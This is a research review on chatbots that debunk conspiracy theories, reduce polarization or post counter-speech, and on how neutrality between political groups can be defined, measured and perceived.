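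A chatbot arguing against an old theory can also draw on decades of rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested theories that were only days old. They recruited 472 believers after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversation lowered confidence in the theories by 7.0 and 7.5 points, respectively, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with a list of 15 checked facts about the event.

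The researchers also tested whether the effect carried over to later events. Two months after the Trump experiment, following a second attempt on his life, people from the debunking group were less likely to think the truth would be hidden from the public. But after the Kirk experiment, the conversation made no significant difference to beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they meet it at full strength. Between 24 October and 4 November 2024, 5,432 registered US voters either read an article written by GPT-4o or talked with a chatbot that delivered the same material from a script. Control groups received articles or conversations on other voting topics. Everyone then read published articles containing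 election rumours, such as the claim that non-citizens on the voter rolls could swing Arizona.

The prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. Agreement with rumours that the material had not covered fell by nearly half a point. Trust in the national count rose by 0.16 points at first, but after the election the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. By then the election result had changed Republicans' trust far more than the prebunking.

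These effects are much smaller than DebunkBot's, but the two studies selected different people. Linegar and colleagues did not choose people who believed the rumours, and participants' average agreement with them before the experiment was only 4.7 out of 10. The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. However, only 624 people were in the article version, compared with 4,808 in the chatbot version, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

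### Moving opinions towards the middle

Political disagreement often involves no false claim that a chatbot could correct. Two research teams have nonetheless tested whether a conversation can make opinions less extreme.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans about aid to Ukraine on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant keeping support at its current level. People who chose 4 could not take part. The rest had up to six minutes with a chatbot. In the treatment group, the chatbot argued for option 4, using checked arguments suited to the person's side. These participants ended up 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control group. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed from 1.86 to 1.58 points in the treatment group and did not change in the control group.

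Most people in both groups kept exactly the opinion they had started with, so the average effect came from a minority who changed theirs. The control chatbot was instructed to make participants feel validated and more confident in their original view, which may have kept some of them from changing their minds and widened the difference between the groups.

In an unusually careful follow-up a month later, Walter invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name, a new design and extra questions. About 70% took part, and the effect was still significant. People who did not know the surveys were connected had little reason to give answers that would please the first researcher.

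In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with a written list of the same arguments and with human participants who could earn a dollar by persuading their partner. The effects of the three did not differ significantly. People moved significantly towards the middle after using the chatbot or reading the list, but not after talking to a human. Everyone had started away from the middle and there was no control group without persuasion, so regression to the mean could account for some of the movement. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the chatbot had no clear advantage over the list than that either one changed people's views.

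Hruschka and Appel (2026) compared two styles of argument in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*. In two experiments with 1,035 US adults, a chatbot either argued against one of each participant's most polarized views or talked about something nonpolitical. When it argued, it was either firm and direct or receptive, acknowledging the participant's position and asking questions. Participants who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who had the nonpolitical chat. The receptive version also made participants feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them and more willing to talk to such people in future.

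The middle of a scale is a convenient target for a researcher, but it may not be the most accurate or fairest position. An operator could choose any other target. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

### Evidence, rapport or novelty?

A DebunkBot conversation might persuade people in many ways. The chatbot presents facts that address a person's own reasons for their belief, but it is also patient, polite and wordy, and people may defer to it because they think a machine is impartial. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the original procedure and changed one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants.

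| What the researchers changed | Average fall in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| They told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies | 13.8 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

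Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, confidence fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. It fell by 11.8 points after a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. That message kept an estimated 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range from 58% to about 100%. Several rounds of conversation may help, but most of the effect does not depend on them.

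The novelty of talking to an AI is also a poor explanation for the change in belief. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert and others that they were talking to an AI, though all of them used the same chatbot. This made no significant difference to how much their beliefs changed.

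The case for evidence is good but incomplete. Each comparison in the table could not reliably detect a difference smaller than six or seven points, which is more than half the full effect, so rapport or apparent neutrality could contribute a few points undetected. The version without evidence also changed more than one thing, because the model used stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy instead. Its weak result shows that these are a poor substitute for evidence, but they might still help alongside it.

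"Evidence" also covers more than rebuttal. Pointing out what someone does not know can apparently have some of the same effect. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that when almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on facts and reasoning than it did with older theories, and more often advised caution and asked questions. The effect on belief was still about as large as after the Kirk shooting, when more information was available. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asks believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and people who talked to it also became less convinced.

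It is also uncertain how much the tailoring adds. Rabb and colleagues found that believers in the same theory gave very different reasons for it. Among people who believed in the Great Replacement, the theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant. A stock rebuttal would have missed most of these. That could explain why the fact lists did worse than a conversation after the two shootings, although the lists only set out what was known, without arguing against any theory.

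In the studies of election rumours and immigration, prewritten text did about as well as a chatbot. All participants faced the same rumours or the same question, so the writer could anticipate the relevant arguments. A chatbot is probably most useful when nobody can guess a believer's reasons beforehand, and less useful when a false claim reaches many people in the same form.

### People who think the chatbot is naive

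Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object to treating persuasion as the difference between two ratings taken minutes apart. They accept that randomized experiments can detect an effect, but argue that such experiments miss how people understand what they are talking to, which influences whether they listen.

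The evidence comes from the published transcripts of the 2024 experiments. Resistance was central in the conversations with participants most invested in a theory. Some treated the chatbot as a gullible person. One told it that it took anything written down as the truth, and another wrote: "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others dismissed it as a machine or thought that liberals had programmed it. If researchers don't ask about these impressions, they may attribute an effect to the arguments when it came from how participants saw the chatbot.

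They also doubt that everyone in the treatment group received the same treatment. A one-paragraph prompt produced 1.4 million words of conversation, and the researchers did not control what the model would say. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, for example, the model wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered.

The follow-up data partly address this objection by showing that the conversations produced more than a passing concession to a persistent machine. The change in belief lasted two months in the original experiment, and about half of it remained after five weeks among the believers in antisemitic theories. Walter's disguised survey found an effect after a month.

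Distrust of AI reduces the effect of these conversations but usually doesn't remove it. *Just the Facts* pools three experiments in which 2,594 people had rated their trust in AI beforehand. Those with more trust changed their minds more, but even people with fairly low trust lowered their confidence in their belief by 10.7 points compared with the control group. In Walter's first experiment, participants trusted the persuasive chatbot less than the validating one, but their views still shifted.

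The rest of the objection still holds. Asking the same question again after two months shows whether a rating has lasted, but not what people told their friends or whether arguing with a chatbot left the angriest of them more hostile to AI. Wardle and colleagues worry that some people who resisted may have come away believing more strongly, which an average can hide. Their quotations cannot show how many did, because the people quoted are those who said the chatbot had not convinced them.

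How people perceive their conversation partner may matter more on some topics than others. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) asked people how neutral their partner had seemed in a debate about COVID-19. Those who rated the partner as less neutral tended to change their minds less.

### Who would choose to have this conversation?

The participants in these experiments were paid survey panelists, and the conversation was part of the job. On a platform, nobody would pay Martin to spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot. The experiments estimate how the conversation would affect him if he had it. To predict the effect on a population, a platform would also need to know how many believers would start a conversation and whether those who did would be the persuadable ones.

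Some participants quit even though they were being paid. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking condition, compared with three in the conversation about an unrelated topic and none in the group that read the fact list, although the debunking group was about twice as large as either of the others. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5% left the full conversation, but fewer than 1% left the version with a single message. Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge. They suggest building debunking chatbots into search engines and social media, asking trusted people to recommend them, and advertising. They also warn that believers might see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy, and suggest being open about its goals and instructions. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants about the AI's aim did not clearly weaken the effect, which is encouraging, but those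 participants had already agreed to take part.

The best public evidence of what volunteers do comes from debunkbot.com, which the researchers opened in September 2024 to attract visitors from the news coverage of their study. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, reports that the site had more than 30,000 visitors by January 2025. The vast majority left without finishing a conversation. About a third of those who did finish asked the researchers not to use their data, and this group may well include the most distrustful visitors.

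Of the people who stayed, about 68% leaned towards the Democrats and 11.5% towards the Republicans, and more held a doctorate than had stopped at a high school diploma. They were not the people conspiracy researchers most want to reach. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of the theory they had described, 23% had not moved and 17% were more certain. The site had no control group, so nobody can tell how many of the 17% became more certain because of the chatbot. Some visitors were probably joking, and others had never believed their theory.

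Dollman also tried the site, arguing that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. The chatbot's replies were long, rather evasive and friendly in a customer-service way. It gave its best argument only when Dollman asked for the most damaging piece of evidence against the idea. This topic also shows a problem with the prompt, which instructs the model to talk the visitor out of the belief however open the question is. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of the virus.

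A friendlier manner might keep more people talking, though it may not persuade them any better. In experiments that Rand described to The Wall Street Journal before their publication, an affirming chatbot was no more effective than a neutral one, while a condescending one was somewhat less effective. Condescension from a supposed expert did not make the arguments less persuasive, but it made people less interested in talking. Rand advises friends and relatives to open the website on a phone and persuade the believer to try it on the spot.

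Rand's team has also built bots for Bluesky, a social network similar to X. A user tags a bot under a post, and it replies publicly, assessing whether the post is accurate. Rand said versions for X and Facebook were coming soon, but gave no figures on how many people use the bots or whether the replies change anyone's mind.

Any reader can call the bot, so the believer does not have to volunteer. The conditions also differ from those in the experiments. The single message that kept most of DebunkBot's effect was a private reply to reasons the participant had just written out. A bot on Bluesky works from a post, and its answer appears in front of the author's followers. LLM replies to hateful posts on X were sent under similar conditions, and they did not clearly improve the recipients' behaviour.

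The bot's public reply may do more for the people reading along. X users already ask Grok and a bot from the AI search company Perplexity to check posts, so getting people to use a bot is less of an obstacle when they only want a question answered. *@Grok Is This True?* includes a survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw such fact-checks and their beliefs became more accurate. But the checks were not always dependable. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. On 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false.

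## What would it mean for such a system to be neutral between groups?

When a bot calls a post false or hateful, people on the author's side may suspect that the bot favours the other side. Whether that suspicion is fair depends on what neutrality means, and people use the word for at least five different standards.

The simplest form of neutrality is to apply the same rule to everyone. The software scores every post with the same model and answers every post above the same threshold. Equal error rates are a more demanding standard, under which the software must catch the same share of false or hateful posts in each group and wrongly answer the same share of the other posts. Neutrality can also mean equal numbers of interventions, so that each group receives as many replies as the other, or equal acceptance, so that members of each group approve of the replies to about the same degree. Finally,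 a system can try to take no side on contested questions of value, such as how many refugees a country should admit.

These standards conflict as soon as groups differ in what they post, or in what they regard as false or hateful.

### One rule and two complaints

Suppose two online communities, Upper Town and Lower Town, each publish 10,000 posts a month. Upper Town's posts include 400 falsehoods and Lower Town's include 200. A bot checks every post with the same detector, which catches 90% of falsehoods and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. The bot replies to every flagged post.

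| | Upper Town | Lower Town |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods posted | 400 | 200 |
| Falsehoods the bot answers | 360 | 180 |
| Other posts it wrongly answers | 480 | 490 |
| Total replies | 840 | 670 |
| Share of replies that are deserved | 43% | 27% |

The operator can correctly say that the rule and the error rates are the same for both towns. Residents of Upper Town can still correctly complain that they get 170 more replies than Lower Town, and residents of Lower Town that 73% of the replies they get are wrong, compared with 57% in Upper Town.

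A larger share of the bot's replies are undeserved in Lower Town because people there post fewer falsehoods. The two communities have about the same number of true posts, so the bot makes about the same number of mistakes in each, but Lower Town has only half as many falsehoods for it to catch. In general, let b be the share of a group's posts that are false, d the share of false posts the detector catches, and f the share of true posts it wrongly flags. The share of replies that are deserved is then bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). If two groups have the same d and f but a different b, this share must differ between them unless the detector never flags a true post.

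A better detector would help Lower Town but strengthen Upper Town's complaint. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of true posts, 88% of the replies to Upper Town and 79% of those to Lower Town would be deserved. But Upper Town would receive 408 replies and Lower Town 229, so Upper Town would get almost 80% more, up from 25% more before.

The operator could equalise the number of replies by dropping 170 of Upper Town's at random. The bot would then answer 72% of Upper Town's falsehoods and 90% of Lower Town's, and a community that doubled its falsehoods would receive no more replies than before. The operator could instead make replies in both places equally likely to be deserved. Wrong replies to Lower Town would have to fall from 490 to 240, so a true post in Upper Town would be about twice as likely to draw an undeserved reply as one in Lower Town. Requiring equal acceptance can have even worse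 effects, because the bot may have to leave a falsehood alone if one community cherishes it and rejects every correction.

Equal error rates are the easiest of these standards to defend, because they give every author the same protection against an undeserved reply. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can count replies, but to measure error rates, someone has to read a random sample of each community's posts, including those the bot did not reply to, and decide which are false.

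### Do groups differ in how often they post falsehoods?

The best-known evidence of such a difference comes from Community Notes. *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) describes an analysis of 218,382 English-language notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024. The researchers inferred the party of each post's author from the account's connections and from an LLM's classification of its recent posts, and kept only authors for whom at least two of three methods agreed.

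Raters with differing views found 19,569 of these notes helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* reports that about 70% of the helpful notes were on posts by Republicans and 30% on posts by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. When party was inferred by only one method, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample from X, so the difference is not explained by Republicans posting more.

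Renault and colleagues argue that bias among fact-checkers cannot explain the gap, because people who usually disagree had to approve each note. They think this weakens Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's case for dropping professional fact-checkers.

But raters can only judge notes that somebody has written. Volunteers chose which posts to write about, and they wrote 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats' (60% to 40%). Raters then found 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful and 6.8% of those on Democrats', also a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Together, these differences gave Republicans' posts 2.3 times as many helpful notes. Cross-party approval supports the difference in helpfulness, but not the volunteers' choice of posts. Volunteers may have found more falsehoods in Republicans' posts, or they may have looked harder for them there.

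The helpfulness ratings also apply to the notes, not the posts. If eager volunteers wrote weak notes on sound posts by Democrats, raters would reject more of those notes, and Democrats would look more truthful than they were. The analysis adjusted for the post's topic and its author's follower count, verification and posting volume, but could not adjust for the quality of the notes. There was probably a real difference between the parties on X in those 18 months, because the gap ran in the same direction at both steps. But the 2.3 ratio doesn't estimate how much more often Republicans posted falsehoods. Estimating that would require people from both parties to check a random sample of posts.

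The gap also depended on the subject. Republicans wrote about 82% of the health posts that received helpful notes, but 64% of those on the economy. A bot built only for health claims would therefore probably send an even larger share of its replies to Republicans, even though a focus on health sounds politically neutral.

### Who decides what is hateful?

Hate speech has no equivalent of the police figures that Upper Town and Lower Town might agree to consult about burglaries. Obermaier and colleagues point out that the author of a post may not intend an attack, the person it concerns may or may not feel attacked, and a bystander may disagree with both. Observers judge explicit attacks similarly, and most would recognise Martin's remark about vermin as one. Implicit hate speech, such as a negative stereotype or a sexist meme, is more common, and observers disagree about it more.

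These disagreements change the share of replies that count as deserved. Suppose Lower Town's 200 bad posts are hateful rather than false, and people in Lower Town see only half of them as hateful. If the detector catches both halves equally well, the residents will consider 90 of the 670 replies deserved, or 13%, while the operator will consider 180 deserved, or 27%. The error rates are equal only for people who accept the operator's labels.

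Besides misjudging Black American speech, detectors perform worse in languages for which companies have collected little data. Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, measured this in Ethiopia with 838 hand-labelled posts from 2020 to 2025, a period that includes the war in Tigray. The posts were in Amharic and Afan Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages.

Google's Perspective API could not process Amharic or Afan Oromo. When Chala gave it English translations, it found 52 of the 502 hateful posts that it scored. A model for African languages, which Chala trained further on Amharic examples, caught 64% of the hateful posts in Amharic but only 17% in Afan Oromo. If people wrote the same number of hateful posts in each language, a bot built on this model would answer nearly four times as many in Amharic, even though its operator applied the same rule to everyone.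 Amharic speakers could complain that they were being singled out, and people attacked in Afan Oromo could complain that they were getting too little help.

The model rarely flagged posts that were not hateful, but most of those it did flag were counter-speech, including 17 of the 20 in Amharic. A bot with this weakness would rebuke people who were already countering hate. Wrong flags would also make up a much larger share of all flags in live use than in the audit, where 71% of the posts were hateful. In Amharic, the model wrongly flagged 14% of the posts that were not hateful (20 of 139). If the error rates stayed the same and only 4% of posts were hateful, about one in six of the bot's replies would go to a hateful post. The true share could be higher, because the model would probably flag ordinary posts less often than counter-speech.

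User reports are not a neutral substitute for a detector. Chala interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and counterspeakers, including administrators of pages on opposing political sides. They described rival groups reporting each other's posts. "People use platform rules as weapons in political conflict," one said. If a bot answered the posts that users reported, the better-organised side could direct the bot at its opponents.

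An operator also cannot safely rely on an LLM to check political balance. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognised far-left content with 19.2% accuracy and far-right content with 2.0%. An operator who used such a model to count replies by political side would get the wrong totals.

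### Why both sides can see the same text as slanted

An operator could get all the statistics right and still fail to convince either group that the system is neutral. In the hostile media effect, opposed partisans each see the same material as slanted against them. In the classic demonstration, published by Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in 1985, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each side thought the reports favoured the other.

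A reply that corrects Martin's burglary figures could have the same effect. Martin may see it as taking the refugees' side, while Leyla may resent a reply that treats refugees' crime rate as a reasonable subject. Complaints from both sides are therefore weak evidence that a reply is balanced, because a somewhat slanted reply would attract them too.

People on opposing sides can still agree that a model is slanted. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers on 30 political topics from 24 LLMs, without naming the models. In 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the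 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Democrats and Republicans both saw the models as leaning left, which suggests that something in the answers did lean left. The hostile media effect alone would have led Democrats to see them as leaning right. The researchers mostly chose questions about values and trade-offs, which facts alone cannot settle, so it is less likely that people mistook accurate information for bias. This reasoning does not apply to a bot that corrects false claims, because an accurate correction helps one side in an argument and may look slanted for that reason.

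A short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans. It also made them more ambivalent. That may improve an essay on gun control, but a reply to a claim that burglaries doubled is useless as a correction if it doesn't state whether they did.

### Approximating neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no system can fully achieve it.

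Their argument is partly philosophical. The case for neutrality relies on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The political middle, where Walter's chatbot tried to move people, isn't neutral either, because moderate views are also political positions. Doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is stronger. Nobody can confirm that a system is neutral in its effects, because those are uncertain, or in its maker's intentions, because outsiders can't fully know them.

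Neutrality is also difficult for technical reasons. LLMs learn from text and human feedback that carry political leanings. Their answers vary from one run to the next, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular person.

Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and suggest eight ways developers can approximate it. The table applies each to a bot that comes across Martin's comment about the hostel.

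| Approximation | What the bot or its operator would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Leave political posts unanswered | Martin's claim stands |
| Avoidance | Offer related facts without addressing the claim | The reply may confuse readers, and the choice of facts can suggest a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out every reasonable view of the hostel | Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and weak claims may gain credibility |
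| Output transparency | Reply, and label any slant in the reply | The slant can influence readers despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | Give the same reply whoever wrote the comment | The reply cannot take the person into account |
| Reflective neutrality | Adopt Martin's own outlook | The bot reinforces what he already thinks |
| System transparency | Publish the bot's known biases, instructions and test results | People can see the bias, but it remains |
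| Neutrality through diversity | Let bots with different leanings operate side by side | Readers get contradictory replies and need to know each bot's leaning |

Most of these approaches to neutrality were designed for an assistant that people consult, and some make little sense for counter-speech. A bot that mirrors Martin's opinions will not counter them. One that refuses to respond avoids bias in what it writes but corrects nothing, and if it refuses more often on one side's topics, it is biased overall.

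Uniform neutrality fits a reply bot better, but it conflicts with tailoring replies to the user. Fisher and colleagues write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where the model's answer to a message x should be about the same whatever it has been told about the user (K or L). Cima and colleagues gave their best-rated model a commenter's earlier comments. Those comments might reveal the person's politics, religion or ethnicity, and the model could then treat people differently because of them.

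An attempt at balance can also go too far. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, which they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o classified the answers and its labels matched human judgment in 75% of a small sample. Both models are now old, but a counter-speech bot that behaved this way would treat the equal dignity of refugees as one opinion among several, and it could not do much for Leyla.

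### How AI companies test for political bias

The companies that make the underlying models have adopted narrower definitions of neutrality that they can measure. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are similar but take opposing political perspectives, such as one favouring Democratic healthcare policy and one favouring Republican policy. Another LLM grades whether the two answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported, and records whether the model mentioned opposing views and whether it refused.

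In a November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from more even-handed responses to requests for funny political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. The best models now score too close to 100% for the test to distinguish between them.

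OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. Its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model looks for five faults in the answers:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
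- covering one side selectively
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The GPT-5 models, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to actual users showed signs of political bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

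Each company chose its own definition and used its own model as the main grader. GPT-5 was close to objective on ordinary questions by OpenAI's measure, but came fifth out of six on Anthropic's test. Anthropic also checked its results with GPT-5 as the grader and found broadly similar scores. It acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that its test mainly covers US politics and single replies to short requests.

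For a reply bot, the larger gap is that neither test covers how the bot selects whom to answer, because both start when a user asks something. A model with a perfect score could still power the bot that sends 840 replies to Upper Town and 670 to Lower Town.

The companies' idea of good conduct is also hard to reconcile with counter-speech. Anthropic has trained Claude on traits that include the belief that it is not the model's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. Pushing people in this way is the purpose of a counter-speech bot. Developers who build on Claude can give it other instructions, as Rabb and colleagues did for their debunking chatbot. But by default, a model that aims at neutrality does not challenge Martin's opinions unless he asks it to.

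### One government's definition

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, President Donald Trump had signed an order that requires LLMs bought by US federal agencies to seek the truth and be ideologically neutral. The order bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Its main example of an ideology that distorts answers is diversity, equity and inclusion.

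Hall, who co-wrote the study of perceived slant, objected in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to get documentation from vendors and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. These requirements are mostly about disclosure, like the system transparency that Fisher and colleagues describe, and do not establish when an answer is biased.

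The order covers federal purchases, not bots on social media, but it shows how a definition of neutrality can favor one side. Supporters see it as removing an ideology that developers had put into their models. Critics object that the government calls one set of views on race and gender a distortion and gives no equivalent example from its own side. A bot that explained why a post about a minority was hateful could look neutral to those critics and ideological to the order's supporters.

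### Can a neutral system oppose hatred?

The case for taking sides starts from the principle behind neutrality, which is that people deserve equal respect, so a system should not favour some of their opinions over others. Martin's remark about vermin denies Leyla that respect. A bot that treated his insult and her objection as opinions of equal standing would abandon that principle. Staying silent would also favour the attackers, because hate speech drives targets and bystanders out of discussions.

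Someone can accept all of this and still deny that such a system is neutral, because people disagree about where hatred begins, often along political lines. Almost everyone would call "refugees are vermin" hateful. "Refugees should go home" is harder to classify, and "this town has taken enough refugees" is an ordinary political opinion that some people hear as hostility. Whoever decides what counts as hatred takes a position on immigration, and similar choices arise over religion and gender. An operator who calls the result neutral presents a disputed judgement as a technical setting. Martin could fairly complain about the operator's honesty even if the reply he received was right.

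The two arguments are largely compatible, because one defends what the bot does and the other objects to its operator calling it neutral. An operator could say openly that the bot opposes attacks on people for belonging to a group, and claim neutrality only in the sense that it protects every group by the same rule. Outsiders could test this narrower claim by adapting Anthropic's paired requests. They could take Martin's sentence, replace "refugees" with "locals", and check whether the bot replies as often and as firmly.

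Even this test involves a value judgement. Minorities are targeted particularly often, and some people argue that an insult does more damage when it adds to many others, so the same words should not always get the same reply. The test also doesn't measure totals. If nine out of ten hateful posts in Martin's town were about refugees, a bot that treated every group identically would still send most of its replies to people who share his views on the hostel, and his friends would easily notice.

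## How does suspected political bias change an AI's influence?

In Ballot and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, people who rated their partner as less neutral tended to change their minds less. This does not prove that suspicion makes an AI less persuasive, because people who are hard to persuade may also be quicker to call a partner biased. To separate these explanations, researchers have to create the suspicion themselves without changing the AI's instructions.

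### Warning people about the AI's politics

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans. It covered six economic claims that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Of the people first recruited, 93% believed at least one of these claims. Each participant discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The model was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

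Chance decided what participants read before the conversation.

| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| A general warning that AI systems can be biased | Almost the same as with no warning |
| A warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party | 0.93 |
| The same warning, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | 0.86 |

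The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up the misconception entirely or switched to the economists' statement fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true facts and real photographs. Republicans read that Altman had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and saw a picture of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about a $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a picture of Altman with Trump. An opponent of the company could therefore make the same chatbot look biased toward either party without lying.

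Even after the strongest warning, agreement fell 72% as much as it did without a warning. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, but the partisan warnings raised suspicion in both parties and left no significant difference between them. The warnings reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40).

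The 28% may be an underestimate. Every participant started out agreeing with a misconception, and no control group discussed an unrelated topic, so some of the fall in agreement may be regression to the mean. If agreement would have fallen by 0.2 points without any persuasion, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 points, or 34%. The 28% could also be too high, because some warned participants may have changed their minds but not wanted to admit it to a source they had just been told to distrust. The experiment covers only one short conversation with one model, so it cannot show what months of political attacks would do.

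The strongest warning also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. This could matter more than the lost persuasion for a chatbot like DebunkBot, which can only persuade people who choose to talk to it.

### Reasonable doubt or party loyalty?

Source credibility is one explanation for the loss, since people give less weight to a source they think is slanted. This can be reasonable, even for someone with no hostility to the bot's operators. Suppose Martin thinks there is an 80% chance that burglaries doubled, and a bot tells him the claim is false. If he expects the bot to call false claims false 90% of the time and true claims false 10% of the time, its verdict is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, and his confidence should fall to about 31%. If he instead thinks the bot is slanted to protect refugees and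 would call the claim false 60% of the time even if it were true, the verdict is only one and a half times as likely if the claim is false, and his confidence should fall only to about 73%.

The other explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to reject unwelcome evidence. Once Martin sees the bot as an opponent, agreeing with it would feel like losing to the other side.

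DiGiuseppe and Robison expected people who simply discounted the chatbot to put in less effort, and people defending their side to argue back or dismiss its evidence. A second LLM compared the transcripts in pairs and judged which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. Participants who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive. The researchers see this as closest to motivated reasoning.

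Their other results fit that explanation less well. Motivated reasoning should be strongest among committed partisans and people who distrust the other party, but the warnings had no significantly larger effect on either group. The warnings also reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the position of the participant's own party. Participants who argued back were not necessarily defending their party, because a sensible person also questions a doubtful source more closely. On the other hand, the general warning gave people a reason for caution but changed almost nothing, so the direction of the supposed bias clearly mattered. Party loyalty and reasonable caution probably both contributed.

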